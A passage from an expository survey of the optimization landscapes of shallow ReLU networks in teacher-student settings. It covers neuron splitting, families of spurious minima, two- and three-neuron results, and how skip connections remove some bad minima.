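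Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explained part of this improvement. Replacing one neuron w of a spurious minimum with two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1, does not change the function, and the wider network is again at a critical point. But the two neurons can now move in opposite directions, to αw + εu and (1 − α)w − εu.

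The inputs of the two copies always add up to w·x. If both are positive or both are negative, the sum of their outputs is the same as before the split. If they have opposite signs, which happens only for x close to the hyperplane w·x = 0, the sum is larger. The split therefore raises the student's output near that hyperplane and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If a suitably weighted average of the student's output there is too low, the loss falls, and the former minimum has become a saddle point.

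Safran and colleagues prove that every spurious minimum with n ≤ k has at least one neuron that can be split to turn the minimum into a saddle point, provided that the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They could not prove that all minima meet this condition, but every minimum they found did, in experiments with 500 random starts for each k from 6 to 100. At those minima, splitting any of the neurons produced a saddle point.

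Extra neurons remove some bad minima but make the loss less regular near the global minima. With n = k, the loss curves upwards in every direction around each global minimum, so gradient descent that starts close enough converges to it. With n > k, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical global minimum, and the PL* condition on the gradient also fails there.

The theorem concerns only minima that a wider network inherits from a narrower one. Safran and colleagues warned that new minima might appear when n exceeds k.

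### The hierarchy of minima in larger networks

Bad local minima do appear, according to *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Jie Huang, Bruno Loureiro and Stefano Sarao Mannelli, April 2026), which uses the same setting of orthonormal teacher vectors and Gaussian inputs. The loss depends on the student's weights only through their inner products with one another and with the teacher's vectors, so the conditions for a critical point are a fixed set of equations, whatever the input dimension.

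The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point away from a teacher vector instead of towards one. Such a neuron causes a large error, and the others tilt to compensate until the gradient is zero. This compensation keeps the misdirected neuron from turning round. As more neurons point the wrong way, the others have more error to compensate for, and eventually the arrangement becomes unstable. Each family has its own loss value, so training stops at a few discrete levels.

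Huang and colleagues simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a 17-neuron teacher. The columns show the share of runs that ended in each family:

| Student neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
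| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

About 4% of the runs with 17 neurons and 19% of those with 18 ended outside these families. One extra neuron eliminates the minima with a single misdirected neuron, as the splitting argument suggests. Minima with two or more misdirected neurons still exist, but they are new arrangements that involve the extra neuron, so splitting a neuron or adding an inactive one cannot produce them.

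According to the paper's text, nearly all of 1,000 starts reached zero loss with one extra neuron, but in the larger count 59% did. The rate for two extra neurons also varies. In the same paper's comparison of optimisers, 77.5% of runs with 19 neurons reached the global minimum when only the input weights were trained, and 99.5% did when both layers were trained. The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact rates depend on the details of the runs.

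### Learning a linear function

The June 2026 study by Tinaz and colleagues comes closest to separable classification, because its target is the linear function a·x, whose sign labels the inputs in a linearly separable way. The inputs are Gaussian and the network is

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) − v₂σ(w₂·x),

with both layers trainable. When v₁ and v₂ are positive, the average loss has two kinds of stationary points. One kind is the global minimum, where v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a. The other has

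v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca, with c > 0 or c < −1.

For c > 0, both neurons are active when a·x is positive, and their outputs differ by a·x, so the network fits this half of the inputs perfectly. When a·x is negative, both neurons are inactive and the network outputs zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the value for every c > 0 is ¼‖a‖², half the loss of a network that always outputs zero. For c < −1, the network instead fits the inputs where a·x is negative and outputs zero where a·x is positive.

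These points are non-strict saddles, meaning that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. They form continuous valleys along which the loss is constant. At a strict saddle, the loss curves downwards in some direction, and a small perturbation along it lets gradient descent escape.

Tinaz and colleagues prove that gradient descent nevertheless avoids the valleys if the initial weights are small and the two neurons' output weights start with opposite signs. If the number of training examples n is at least a constant times the dimension d, the network converges to the global minimum at an exponential rate, except with probability exponentially small in d. The neurons first align with a and −a, then grow, and then converge quickly. The same sequence appears in the small-weight analyses of separable data, and here it holds for a finite sample and discrete steps.

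When the output weights of a two-neuron network are initialized from a Gaussian, they have the same sign in half of runs. In experiments that trained both layers, the runs that got stuck were exactly those with equal signs. The probability that all output weights have the same sign falls quickly as the number of neurons grows.

The result does not transfer directly to labels of ±1. Gaussian inputs come arbitrarily close to the hyperplane a·x = 0, so the margin is zero. The targets are also the values of a·x, not their signs, and no finite ReLU network matches the signs exactly on all Gaussian inputs. With Gaussian inputs and targets a·x, a ReLU network learns the linear function reliably only if it starts with neurons of both signs. Reaching zero loss on separable data with two labels also requires neurons of both signs at the start.

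### Two neurons and three neurons

Two results from October 2026 describe the critical points of very small networks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher and a student with two neurons each, output weights of 1 and Gaussian inputs. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. They prove that every critical point at which both student weight vectors are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle point with a direction of downward curvature. This settles Yuandong Tian's 2017 conjecture for angles up to 90°.

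At the most important saddle, both student neurons point along the bisector of the teacher's two vectors, and the network acts as a single neuron. For teacher vectors at right angles, the lengths of the two student vectors add up to about 1.51. Three other kinds of saddle exist:

- Both neurons point directly away from the bisector.
- One neuron points along the bisector and the other away from it.
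- The two neurons tilt out of the teacher's plane in opposite directions, which requires at least three input dimensions.

Training from small weights passes close to the first saddle. During early alignment, both student neurons turn towards the bisector. As they grow, they compete for the same part of the target, and the small difference between them widens until each reaches its own teacher vector. Li and colleagues prove that training from typical small initial weights converges to a global minimum in this way. The loss can stay almost constant for a long time near the saddle, as the accuracy did in Wang and Ma's two-input example, although no bad minimum causes this plateau.

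This guarantee fails for a teacher with three neurons, whatever the student's width. In the same month, Jakob Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher in two dimensions whose three vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student with three or more neurons, the average loss over Gaussian inputs has a spurious local minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive. This minimum is isolated if the student has three neurons and flat if it has more.

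The splitting argument explains why width does not help here. At the three-neuron minimum, the student's output is too high on average along the boundary of one neuron. Dividing that neuron would raise the output there further, so splitting cannot lower the loss. The network stays at a local minimum even if the neuron is divided into any number of parallel copies. By contrast, at the minima that Safran and colleagues examined, every neuron had some direction in which the output near its boundary was too low.

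A different change to the network, adding a skip connection, does remove such minima in some cases. The teacher and student can each add a linear function b·x to their output, and the student trains b. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights then has zero loss, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive, its vectors lie in a common plane, and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They conjecture that the condition on the plane is unnecessary.

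The proof uses the identity σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z to split each network into a part built from absolute values, which is the same at x and −x, and a linear part. For Gaussian inputs, these two parts contribute separately to the loss. Without the skip connection, the student's weight vectors have to match both parts of the teacher at once, and the gradients from the two parts can cancel at a positive loss. With the skip connection, b can fit the linear part whatever the neurons do, so the neurons only have to fit the absolute-value part.

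Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified these theorems. Generative AI played a substantial part in finding the results and writing the formal proofs. The paper sketches the proofs, and the full versions are in a public repository.

These results describe the shape of the loss and do not show that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues also give a version for finite samples with targets from the teacher. It covers only minima that are the lowest point within a ball of a fixed radius, and only if the sample is close enough to Gaussian for that radius.

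The separable example with x = 1, 2 and 3 still has a bad local minimum when the network has a skip connection. Both neurons are active on all three points, so the outputs lie on a line even after the skip connection adds a trainable linear function. The squared error therefore cannot fall below 2/3 near that minimum.
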